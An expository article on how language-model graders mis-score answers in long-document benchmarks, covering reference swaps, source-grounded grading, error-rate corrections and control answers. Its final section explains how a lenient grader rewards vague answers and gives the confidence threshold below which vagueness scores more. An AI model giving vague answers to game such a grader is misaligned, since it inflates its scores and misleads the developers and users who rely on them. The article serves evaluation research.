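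The expert also compared the answers with the reference rather than the source paragraphs, so the precision figure doesn't account for bad references. One question asks which profession Boris Barnet shares with Baltasar Kormákur. The reference is "film director", although the paragraphs also support "actor". If a model answered "actor", the grader and the expert could both reject it, and this would count as agreement.

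GPT-4o mini, the grader in the LoCoMo audit, has also done well on ordinary answers. *EverMemOS* (2026), a paper on another memory system, took 25 questions from LoCoMo and 25 from LongMemEval and had five people judge each generated answer. The grader agreed with them 98.4% of the time on LoCoMo and 99.2% on LongMemEval, which corresponds to 123 and 124 of the 125 human verdicts on each benchmark.

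The LoCoMo result says very little about wrong answers, however, as another of the paper's statistics shows. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement p for the agreement e that would be expected by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

For LoCoMo, κ is 0.891 and p is 0.984, which makes chance agreement e about 0.85. It is that high only if about 92% of the verdicts are the same. If most of the answers were correct, only about 2 of the 25 were wrong. A grader that accepts most vague answers could easily pass such a check because the sample might not include any.

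### Why the results differ

| Study | Grading model | Answers graded | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penfield, vague | GPT-4o mini | Deliberately wrong | 62.81% | Not tested |
| Penfield, specific | GPT-4o mini | Deliberately wrong | About 11% | Not tested |
| Chae and colleagues | GPT-4o | Ordinary | About 3% | 15% |
| Rorseth and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Ordinary | 0.9% | 0% |

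A grader's false-accept rate depends on the wrong answers it has to judge. If a share v of a system's wrong answers is vague and the rest contain specific errors, the audit's figures imply

false-accept rate = 0.63v + 0.11(1 − v)

The rate is 11% when none of the wrong answers are vague, about 16% when a tenth are, and 37% when half are. A system that often states a wrong value, as GPT-4o did when decoys misled it in the experiments by Ghaffari and colleagues, would stay near the low end of this range. A system that replies in generalities when it can't find the fact would have many more wrong answers accepted.

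Even with no vague answers, the formula gives a higher rate than either study of ordinary answers found, so the mix of answers can't be the whole explanation. The prompts also differ. Chae and colleagues required a comprehensive answer and Rorseth and colleagues an equivalent one, whereas several LoCoMo prompts require only that the answer be on the same topic. A grader that requires completeness can reject correct answers, because an official reply can include details that a correct answer doesn't need. This may be why the legal grader rejected so many of them.

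Most HotpotQA answers are names, dates or short phrases, and the models had to give only the final answer, so they had little room to be vague. A question about someone's plans or feelings in a long conversation is much easier to answer in general terms.

Grading models differ in strictness on the same answers. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) compared three memory methods on 100 LoCoMo questions with four graders: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-v3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5. All four ranked the same method first, and their scores for individual answers correlated at 0.64 to 0.85. Claude Haiku was the strictest grader and DeepSeek the most lenient.

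These studies differ in all of these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributes. Finding out would require giving several graders the same mix of vague, specific but wrong, and correct answers, and varying only the prompt.

### Giving the grader the document instead

A grader that has the source text could check details that a short reference leaves out. Šindelář and Bojar tested such graders in a competition described in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*. The graders received the source text, a question and an answer, but no reference answer, and rated the answer from 0 to 100. The organisers then tampered with the items in ways that should have brought most ratings close to zero.

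| Grading model | Ordinary items | Shuffled answer or wrong source text | Garbled or swapped question | Answer to another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 82.9 | 32.9 | 59.4 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65.5 | 13.3 | 26.4 | 49.4 |
| Mistral-7b | 62.5 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 58.8 |

The paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which results belong in the last two columns, and the table here follows the captions. Either way, Mistral-7b hardly distinguished ordinary items from nonsense. Gemma-3-27b gave average ratings of about 60 or more in both tests.

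Some high ratings for items with a swapped question were deserved. One text about a political party's election committee came with a question about how bacteria produce human insulin. One model replied that the text didn't contain this information, and Gemma rated the reply 100. But Gemma also gave 95 to a fluent explanation of insulin production that had nothing to do with the text. Šindelář and Bojar think correct refusals probably don't fully explain why the ratings fell so little.

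The graders may have responded to the amount of relevant information instead of checking whether it answered the question. One team supplied unedited excerpts from the source text as answers to its own questions, and these were rated 70.1 on average. The team's actual answers in another part of the competition averaged 68.0.

Graders that had the source text could also miss simple errors. In one item, a model had to decide whether a politician's statement was true and which section it came from. The correct answer was "TRUE, SECTION C", and the source text ended with an assessment that the statement was true. Gemma still gave the answer "FALSE, SECTION C" a rating of 100. A grader with the reference answer could have caught this error by comparing the two strings.

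The three models in this competition are small, but larger ones can also be too lenient. *MLCR v1.1* describes a test on long medical files by Wisedocs, which sells software for reviewing medical records. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, and some other graders often accepted an answer whose overall account of the patient was roughly right, even when individual claims were wrong. Wisedocs added an instruction to check every visit number, date, attribution and conclusion against the source before accepting an answer. A grader can do this only if it has the source, because a short reference answer won't contain most of those details.

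## What a grading model relies on when it gives a verdict

A grading model may accept "£438 million" for the Harwick tunnel because the figure matches the reference answer. It may also have learned the figure from news reports or, if it has the transport report, found it on page 263. The verdict is the same in each case, so a correct verdict doesn't show which source the grader used. Researchers can find out by making the sources disagree or by removing one.

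### Swapping the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether the grader's verdicts changed to match. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. They replaced the original reference, "Shere Khan", with "Bing Russell", an actor's name that answers a different question. For every question, GPT-4o wrote two full-sentence answers, one to fit each reference, and the grader judged both answers against both references. With the swapped reference, the grader should accept Bing Russell and reject Shere Khan.

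The researchers measure how far a grader departs from the reference by an accuracy gap:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

Each accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the supplied reference, across both answers to every question. A grader that always follows the reference scores 100% with both the original and the swapped references, so its gap is zero. A grader that ignores the reference and judges every answer correctly by the facts would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones.

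The test covered thirteen grading models and four sets of factual questions. A random swap replaced the original reference with another answer of the same type, such as one name with another, while a plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The researchers kept only swapped references that none of the thirteen models judged correct. The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions, and its last two columns break down the results with swapped references.

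| Grading model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | Matching answers accepted | Non-matching answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

Most of GPT-4o's errors came from wrongly rejecting answers, although its 49.8% score looks like guessing. It rejected 86% of the answers that matched the swapped reference and most of the answers that didn't. It behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, which is impossible when the two conflict. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B accepted nearly all matching answers, but it made the opposite mistake of accepting about a quarter of the original, true answers, which the reference now contradicted.

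Lee and colleagues tested whether a conflict with the grader's knowledge causes these errors by removing the conflict. They took questions on which a grader's own answer differed from the reference, and used the grader's answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost disappeared, so the errors evidently came from the graders' beliefs rather than an inability to do the task. The gap was also wider when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and narrower for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

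Telling GPT-4o to judge by the reference alone and ignore outside knowledge only partly closed its gap on SciQ, from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason before the verdict raised the gap to 66.2. On the *Jungle Book* question, the grader wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected the answer that matched the reference. With plausible swaps, however, reasoning narrowed the gap from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

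A grader that refuses to accept Bing Russell is right about the book, but in a long-document test the document determines the answer, and a grader can't work out what is on page 263 from general expertise. References do contain errors, as the LoCoMo audit found, and a grader that overrides them may make the score more accurate. *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026) prompts three graders to judge mainly from their knowledge of telecommunications and to treat the reference only as a "semantic guide". That may suit engineering questions, where general expertise bears on the answer.

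### Whether a more capable grader helps

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in larger models, and their results support this for models that give a verdict without reasoning first. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap grew from 42.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B to 49.3 for the 32B version and 57.6 for the 72B version. In the Llama-3.1 family, it shrank a little, from 48.0 points for the 8B version to 41.1 for the 70B version.

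But the claim doesn't hold for capability in general. GPT-5's gap is 2.3 points on SciQ and at most 2.8 across all four question sets and both kinds of swap. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B has a gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Size also matters among the reasoning models. The 4B reasoning Qwen has a gap of 40.0 points on SciQ, and with random swaps its gap is larger than the 30B reasoning model's on every question set.

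Training a model to reason seems to help a great deal, at least when the model is large enough, but asking GPT-4o to reason can make its verdicts worse. The Qwen comparison is better evidence for the benefit of training than the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which differ in much more than reasoning. A tester who can choose the grader should therefore avoid GPT-4o for documents that contradict common knowledge.

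### Novels, invented worlds and altered documents

Long-document tests deliberately create situations similar to a swapped reference. A tester may change the final cost on page 263 to £451 million and update the reference to match. If the grader's training data included news reports of the original £438 million, it may then reject £451 million even though that answer matches the page. The same can happen if testers rename the characters of a well-known novel to stop models answering from memory.

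Unaltered fiction can also conflict with a grader's prior knowledge. In the novel *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, Dorothy wears silver shoes, but the film made the ruby slippers famous. A grader that relies on common knowledge could reject the correct answer, "silver". The same risk arises with fiction that reuses real names, such as an alternative history in which a different side wins a war. The risk is small for a minor character in an obscure novel, because the grader has no prior knowledge that could contradict the text.

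Plausible swaps indicate the size of this risk better than random ones, which can produce answers that few documents would give, such as an actor as Mowgli's enemy. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22.0 points on SciQ and by 13.0 on NQ-Open, a set of general questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 1.3 points on SciQ and by 1.2 on NQ-Open.

Graders also differ in the direction of their errors. When GPT-4o errs, it mostly penalises models for following the document. The 4B reasoning Qwen, with random swaps on SciQ, accepted 76% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. In a test with altered documents, a grader that accepts such answers would reward a model for ignoring the text and answering from memory, which is the behaviour the alteration was meant to expose.

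*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) provides an unstaged example. Researchers checked 30 verdicts by the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which was meant to ask who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The tested model thought it was about the characters' names and replied, correctly, that they have none. The grader accepted this based on its own knowledge, even though the reference answer was about the film. Given how the question is worded, a person might well have accepted it too.

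### Grading without a reference

When a test has no reference answers, the grader has to rely on its own knowledge and whatever else is in the prompt. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first checked what each grading model knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference and where it appeared. Across three languages, the graders tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though this maximum is a poor guide to a typical test. The reversals generally agreed with human judgments on a subset of the answers, so the reference was correcting the graders rather than just making them stricter.

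*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar generosity in twelve grading models, whose ratings of responses to 5,000 prompts bunched near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this happens because most responses seem good when a grader sees them on their own. A fluent answer about the tunnel that gives £412 million would probably seem good too.

Graders without a reference can also be too strict. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested graders on calculation questions about solar-cell materials, for which a program can determine the right verdict. With the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict 99.4% of the time. A grader that saw only the question and the answer being graded was right 84.9% of the time. It accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the correct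 ones. Qwen3-8B, a weaker grader, accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers even with the key.

A grader's own guess at the answer may explain some of these false rejections. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade answers to factual questions without any supporting material. It flagged 54% of the correct answers as wrong when it saw the question too, and 20% when it saw only the answer. The researchers suggest that seeing the question led the grader to form its own answer and use it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanation.

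### One right answer or many

The same study directly compared references with source material. It used 500 pairs of answers from HaluEval, each with one correct answer and one invented one. It scored the grader by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers the grader flags and the share of correct answers it does not flag, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.645 as a grader when given only the question and the answer. Adding the relevant background knowledge raised its score to 0.852, and adding the reference answer instead raised it to 0.919. Giving it both raised the score about 0.05 above the knowledge alone. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. The reference answer helped partly because correct answers here repeat it, which makes them easy to accept. It was only slightly more useful than the background knowledge for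 the harder task of catching invented answers, with 88% caught compared with 85%.

Kumar and colleagues found the opposite with news summaries. They gave the grader machine-written summaries whose errors people had already marked, and varied the accompanying material.

| What the grader saw besides the summary | Correct sentences flagged as wrong | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
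| The article | 31% | 0.769 |
| A reference summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and a reference summary | 70% | 0.618 |

The human-written reference summary was correct, but it didn't improve the grader's verdicts on its own, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts. If the machine's summary includes a fact that the reference leaves out, the grader calls it an error, even when the article confirms it. Kumar and colleagues think the grader relies more on the reference because comparing two short texts takes less work than searching an article, but they didn't test that. The result comes from one set of summaries and one grader.

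In long-document tests, the value of a reference answer depends on the question. "What was the total cost of the Harwick tunnel?" has one answer, and the grader should have it. A question about how two sisters' relationship changes over a novel has many good answers, and a grader given only one of them may mark down correct points that the reference leaves out. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that compared 624 answers with references were too lenient in 5 cases and too strict in 66, mostly because the references were incomplete.

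### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A grader might reject "£412 million" because the figure seems too low for a tunnel, while missing that page 263 withdraws it. The verdict would be correct, but the grader could still accept the next outdated answer, and a test that records only verdicts can't detect this problem.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, scored the grader's reason as well as its verdict. They used the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the publisher records which document replaces which. Each answer cited a document as the specification for a technology, and the grader judged whether the citation was valid on a given date. The grader was given the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, usually without being told that one had replaced the other. The researchers counted an outdated citation as caught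 only if the grader objected to that document on the grounds that a newer one had replaced it.

In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro received only the citation and objected to all 24 outdated ones, but it gave the right reason for just 11. Qwen 2.5 32B received both texts and objected to 42 of 48 outdated citations. It also objected to 43 of 48 citations of the same documents on dates before their replacement, when the documents were still valid. It apparently flagged old documents without checking the dates, a problem that its high catch rate alone would not have revealed.

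A grading model's reasons also matter when the answer is correct. When given both texts, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current document, and Gemini objected to 22, but none of these objections was that the document was out of date. Counting every objection as a false alarm would have made both models look poor at judging whether a document is current.

The main experiment added a line from a list of replacements that was missing half its entries. Where an entry was missing, the line described the outdated document as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each grader caught.

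| Grading model | Both texts only | With the incomplete list | With a warning that the list is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

In most of the missed cases, the grader passed the answer without objection. With the warning, three graders again caught most of the missed cases, but the warning also brought back false alarms about older documents that were still valid. GPT-5.5's false alarms rose from 0 to 8 out of 48.

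Here the graders relied on a short supplied statement over other evidence, which is almost the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if a grader overrides a statement that conflicts with a strong belief but follows one that conflicts only with something it would have to infer. Shah and colleagues leave open why their graders followed the list. Doing so was reasonable up to a point, because nothing in the prompt suggested that the list was incomplete.

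A grader's explanation can also fail to match its verdict. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), language models graded students' mathematics solutions that experts had already scored. In two of the cases the paper examines, the grader identified the student's key error but still gave too many marks. Reading explanations is a useful check, but it won't catch every wrong score.

### What giving the grader the document can fix

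In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, retrieved facts made up for much of what the references lacked. The references had caused 26 answers that people judged correct to be marked wrong. Graders with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while graders with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

A grader can also use the document to catch errors that look like caution. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its sources didn't give a cost. The grader found nothing wrong in three separate runs without the sources. When it had them, it pointed to a passage that gave a price range per square foot.

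A better grading model doesn't make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against source texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive model without the source was less accurate than the cheapest model with it, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much.

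A grader that has the document may still miss a wrong reference answer. If the tunnel item's reference were the outdated "£412 million", the grader could in principle find page 263 and object. The experiments with the incomplete list and the reference summaries suggest that it would often follow the short reference answer instead, though neither tested exactly this case.

### Why the grader may fail where the model failed

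When the whole report is in the grader's context window, passages compete for its attention just as they do for the model it is grading. The grader has the advantage of an answer to search for. If that answer is "£438 million", the figure literally matches page 263, so confirming it is easier than finding it. But to reject "£412 million", the grader has to find the note on page 263 without a matching figure to guide it, which is as hard as the original task. The wrong answer also matches page 41, which makes the grader even more likely to stop there.

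There is some evidence that graders have trouble using long sources. Kumar and colleagues tested a grader on the HaluEval summaries, which they describe as long-document summarisation. Giving it the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. They think the grader couldn't use a source that long, though they didn't test the effect of length separately. Having it restate the source before judging lowered accuracy to 0.665, although a similar copying step had helped a model solve problems in Du and colleagues' experiments.

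Stronger graders may handle long texts better. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), graders picked the better of two responses to a long text, so guessing would be right half the time. The accuracy of Kev-4B, a small model designed for quick decisions, fell from 78.0% at 4,000 tokens to 44.4% at 64,000, although the last figure rests on nine items. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length. Even the longest texts were only about half as long as the transport report. Choosing between two responses may also be easier than judging one, because the grader can check the points where they differ.

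Grading takes less computation when the source is shortened, but the grader can then miss relevant evidence. When Kumar and colleagues gave the grader only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it still found 98% as many errors as it had with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. For the claim that the tunnel cost £412 million, however, the closest sentence is on page 41, so the grader could miss page 263, just as a model that reads only selected pages could.

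The person who wrote the tunnel question already knows which two pages are needed to answer it. Giving the grader those pages along with the reference would remove the need to search for them. On HaluEval, combining the reference with background knowledge improved results, which suggests that this would work for questions with one right answer. However, the test's makers must have marked the evidence, and if they marked only page 41, the grader will miss the same evidence as the model.

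## How grading errors change a score, and how to measure them

A test's score is made up of the correct answers that the grader didn't reject and the wrong answers that it let through:

s = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)f

Here s is the observed score, θ is the true accuracy, r is the false-reject rate and f is the false-accept rate. If 60% of a system's answers are correct, r is 10% and f is 20%, the score is 54% from correct answers plus 8% from wrong ones, or 62%.

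False accepts affect weak systems most, because they give more wrong answers, and false rejects affect strong systems most. The two kinds of error cancel when the true accuracy θ equals f/(f + r), where f is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts and r is the share of correct answers it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It overstates accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%.

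### A worse system with a better score

In the LoCoMo audit, GPT-4o mini accepted 62.81% of vague wrong answers and about 11% of specific ones. Suppose it accepts wrong answers from two invented systems at these rates and never rejects a correct answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 70% |
| Wrong answers | 40%, all vague | 30%, all specific |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 62.81% | 11% |
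| Observed score | 60 + 25.1 = 85.1% | 70 + 3.3 = 73.3% |

System B is 10 points more accurate than System A but scores about 12 points lower. A would still score higher as long as more than about 43% of its wrong answers were vague and the rest were specific.

Penfield concludes from the audit that score differences below the 63% acceptance rate are "not interpretable". The example shows that a 12-point difference can indeed mislead, but the acceptance rate is the wrong threshold. If both systems have the same error rates, subtracting one score from the other gives

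s_B − s_A = (1 − f − r)(θ_B − θ_A)

Fiedler (2026) derives this relation in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. As long as f and r add up to less than one, the better system still scores higher, but the gap shrinks. With f at 63% and no false rejections, a true gap of 10 points appears as 3.7 points. Every score under that grader would lie between 63% and 100%, so no two systems could differ by more than 37 points, and anyone applying Penfield's rule would dismiss every comparison.

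Comparisons between systems go wrong when the grader's error rates differ from one system to the other. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, two systems with the same true accuracy θ will have scores that differ by (1 − θ)(f_A − f_B), where f_A and f_B are the rates at which it accepts each system's wrong answers. At 60% accuracy and the audit's two rates, the difference is 21 points. Readers therefore need to know what kinds of wrong answers each system gives, whatever the size of the gap between their scores.

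Scores also vary by chance. According to Penfield's *Proposal*, 56% of comparisons between systems on LoCoMo's individual question categories are statistically indistinguishable from noise. Adding questions would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't make the error rates equal.

### Working back to the true accuracy

Solving the score formula for θ gives

θ = (s − f) / (1 − f − r)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for grading models.

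In the study of Korean fire-safety law, GPT-4o accepted 62.1% of the answers that people also checked, with a false-accept rate of 3.2% and a false-reject rate of 15%. The correction gives (0.621 − 0.032)/(1 − 0.032 − 0.15), or 72.0%, the same share that people marked correct. The two figures had to match because both error rates came from these same answers, so the match only checks the algebra.

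The correction is useful for answers that nobody has checked. In Chae and colleagues' main results, the grader accepted 24.5% of GPT-4o's answers when the model had no legal documents, 44.0% when it had five documents found by a search, and 59.0% when it had the right ones. Corrected with the rates above, these become 26.0%, 49.9% and 68.2%, and the benefit of having the right documents grows from 34 to 42 points. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same in all three conditions, which may not be true because a model without documents could well give vaguer wrong answers. Chae and colleagues also don't state how many answers people checked, so we can't calculate a margin of error for these figures.

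### How many answers people have to check

The error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected accuracy. Lee and colleagues use this standard error:

SE = √[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/w + θ² r(1 − r)/c ] / (1 − f − r)

The grading model marks n answers, and people check w wrong answers and c correct ones. A 95% confidence interval is roughly θ ± 1.96 × SE, where θ is the estimate and SE is its standard error.

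Lee and colleagues' simulations use 1,000 answers marked by the grading model and 200 checked by people, with f at 30% and r at 10%. Suppose the grading model accepts 60% of the 1,000 answers, and the 200 checked by people are half correct and half incorrect. The corrected accuracy is then 50%, with a standard error of 5.2 points. The table compares this with other uses of the same data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
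|---|---|---|
| Grading model alone | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| People's marks alone, 200 random answers | 50% | 43% to 57% |
| People's marks, adjusted by the grading model | 50% | 44% to 56% |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but that interval does not contain the true value. The corrected score's interval does, but it is wider than the interval from the human grades alone. Having the model grade 10,000 answers would reduce the corrected score's margin of error only from 10 points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 answers that people checked.

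If a grader's two error rates are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that both must be below about 15% before the correction can beat human marking alone, even with unlimited machine grading. None of the seven grading models they examined met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which also compares responses.

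The last row of the table uses a method called prediction-powered inference:

θ = h + λ(s − s_h)

Here h is the share of the checked answers that people marked correct, and s_h is the share of the same answers that the grading model accepted. The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the grader is poor, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human marks. This method requires the checked answers to be a random sample of the answers being tested. The Rogan-Gladen correction works even if the checked sample has a different share of correct answers, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both sets.

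*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests prediction-powered inference with only 30 human-marked items to correct a model's grades. The uncorrected grades showed a significant difference between four conditions that didn't really differ. The corrected analysis, repeated with 300 random draws of the 30 items, reported a false difference in 11 of them. Using the 30 human marks alone produced false differences equally often.

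With even fewer checks, the Rogan-Gladen correction can produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate for a film catalogue was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected percentages were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that flagged no faults in a batch where people confirmed 23, and no correction of that zero can recover the missed faults.

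### Getting the error rates right

Statistics that appear to measure a grader's reliability without human marks can fail to show how often the grader is wrong. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the right verdicts were known. A standard measure of internal consistency was nearly the same for Haiku's verdicts (0.5223) as for perfect verdicts (0.5231), because it depended mostly on the set of answers.

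Measured against the correct verdicts, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so checking 200 answers to 20 questions can reveal much less about a grader than checking 200 answers to 200 questions. Zhu calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, which gave an interval of 5.5% to 15.5% for the false-accept rate.

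When answers are whole numbers, a program can replace the human checkers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers to questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, and fixed rules could extract and check 70,431 of them. The two agreed on 99.31%. GPT-5 accepted 351 answers that the rules rejected, and rejected 132 that the rules accepted. *KCSAT-ML* reports no systematic tendency, although the lenient disagreements were nearly three times as common as the strict ones. The lenient disagreements are 0.50% of all the answers, but the false-accept rate is their share of the wrong answers only. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, that rate would be 5%.

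People who check a grader should do so without seeing its verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this can make people more likely to agree with the grader. For long documents, checkers also need the relevant pages.

### When the systems have different rates

Human checking takes less work if the same error rates can be used for several systems. Fiedler tested this on two small models that answered multiple-choice biology questions. The grader, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and had no answer key, so it made far more errors than a grader with one usually would.

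| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Correct answers rejected | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Observed score | 69.9% | 82.6% |

Gemma's actual accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but its graded score was 12.7 points lower, mainly because the grader rejected a quarter of its correct answers. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates widened this false gap to 33.0 points. The correction divides the gap by 1 − f − r, which is 0.38 for Qwen, so it nearly triples the gap without changing its direction.

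Using each model's own rates put Gemma 0.2 points behind, with an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. For Gemma, 1 − f − r was only 0.09, and dividing by a number this small magnifies any error in the estimates. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times the true gap.

The same problem occurs with the invented systems. If people check only System B's answers and apply its 11% false-accept rate to both systems, the corrected accuracy is 83% for A and 70% for B, which widens A's false lead. Correcting A's score with A's own false-accept rate gives the correct accuracy of 60%.

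Fiedler recommends measuring 1 − f − r separately for each system and sharing the rates only if the values are close. Even then, the shared correction can be wrong. On mathematics questions, the two models' values showed no statistically clear difference, and their true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model.

### Control answers

Testers can also check a grader with control answers whose correct marks they know in advance. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) did this for *GPBAM*, a benchmark of 81 German public-law exam cases. For each case, a model writes a complete legal opinion, and three grading models mark it from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference solution (7,080 words on average). The opinion's score is the median of the three marks.

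| Control answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| The case's own reference solution | 100.0 |
| Another case's reference solution | 0.0 |
| A restatement of the facts of the case | 0.0 |

The reference solution for another case is expert legal writing full of citations, so graders that rewarded only style would have given it marks. In an earlier competition, small graders rated shuffled and mismatched answers highly, and they would probably have failed this check.

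However, an exact string comparison would have produced the same three results, even though it would be useless for grading real opinions. Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge that these controls are easy and that they don't validate the scores in between. The models they tested scored between 4.8 and 76.4.

As a further check, Claude Opus 5 regraded 21 of the opinions. Its ranking was similar to the panel's, but its marks rose by only about 0.56 points for each additional point the panel gave. The graders agreed at the bottom of the scale and diverged higher up, where the panel seemed more forgiving of invented statutes and reversed conclusions. No human marks exist for these opinions, so there is no direct evidence of which grader was right.

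Harder controls would resemble the answers that systems give. For the tunnel item, testers could submit "£438m after the settlement", which is correct but reworded, along with the outdated "£412 million" and the vague "The cost changed after a settlement". The wrong answers in the LoCoMo audit were controls of this kind. Swapped references test whether a grader follows the reference at all. Such controls can show what a grader tends to miss, but testers can use their acceptance rates in the correction only if real systems make the same mix of errors.

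### Finding faults in the answer key

"Fantastic Bugs", from the Stanford AI Lab, uses the pattern of answers from many models to look for wrong reference answers and other faults. Models that do well on the whole test should usually do better on each question too. If the stored answer to the tunnel question were "£412 million", strong models that found page 263 would be marked wrong and weaker ones that stopped at page 41 would be marked right. Being marked right on that question would then go with a lower total score, so the method would flag the question for an expert to review.

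The researchers applied this method to nine tests. On the test where it worked best, experts confirmed that 42 of the top 50 flagged questions (84%) were faulty. The faults included wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, people had identified 88 faulty questions out of 997. The researchers reported an error rate of up to 5% in their blog post, but 88 out of 997 is 8.8%. On the revised test, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place.

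Grading errors can be much more common than wrong answer keys. People found about 30 faulty questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, and in 93% of those the fault was in the automatic grading. For example, a grader might reject "$4.00" because the answer key says "4".

The method can't flag a question that every system gets wrong, because there is no pattern to detect. The LoCoMo question about the Ferrari is probably one of these, since no memory system receives the car's name. The method would also miss a wrong key if the strongest systems made the same mistake as the key's author. If a test covers several skills, the method may flag a sound question that requires a skill the top systems lack.

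### What a lenient grader selects for

Developers often try several versions of a system and keep the one with the highest score. If the grader accepts most vague answers, this practice favours versions that give vague answers when they can't find the fact.

Suppose a system has found a possible answer and believes it is correct with probability c. At the audit's rates, giving that answer has a c + 0.11(1 − c) chance of getting a mark, and a vague answer has a 63% chance. "I couldn't find this in the document" presumably has no chance, because it doesn't contain the reference answer. The system therefore gets more marks on average by giving the specific answer if c is above about 58%, and by being vague if c is below that.

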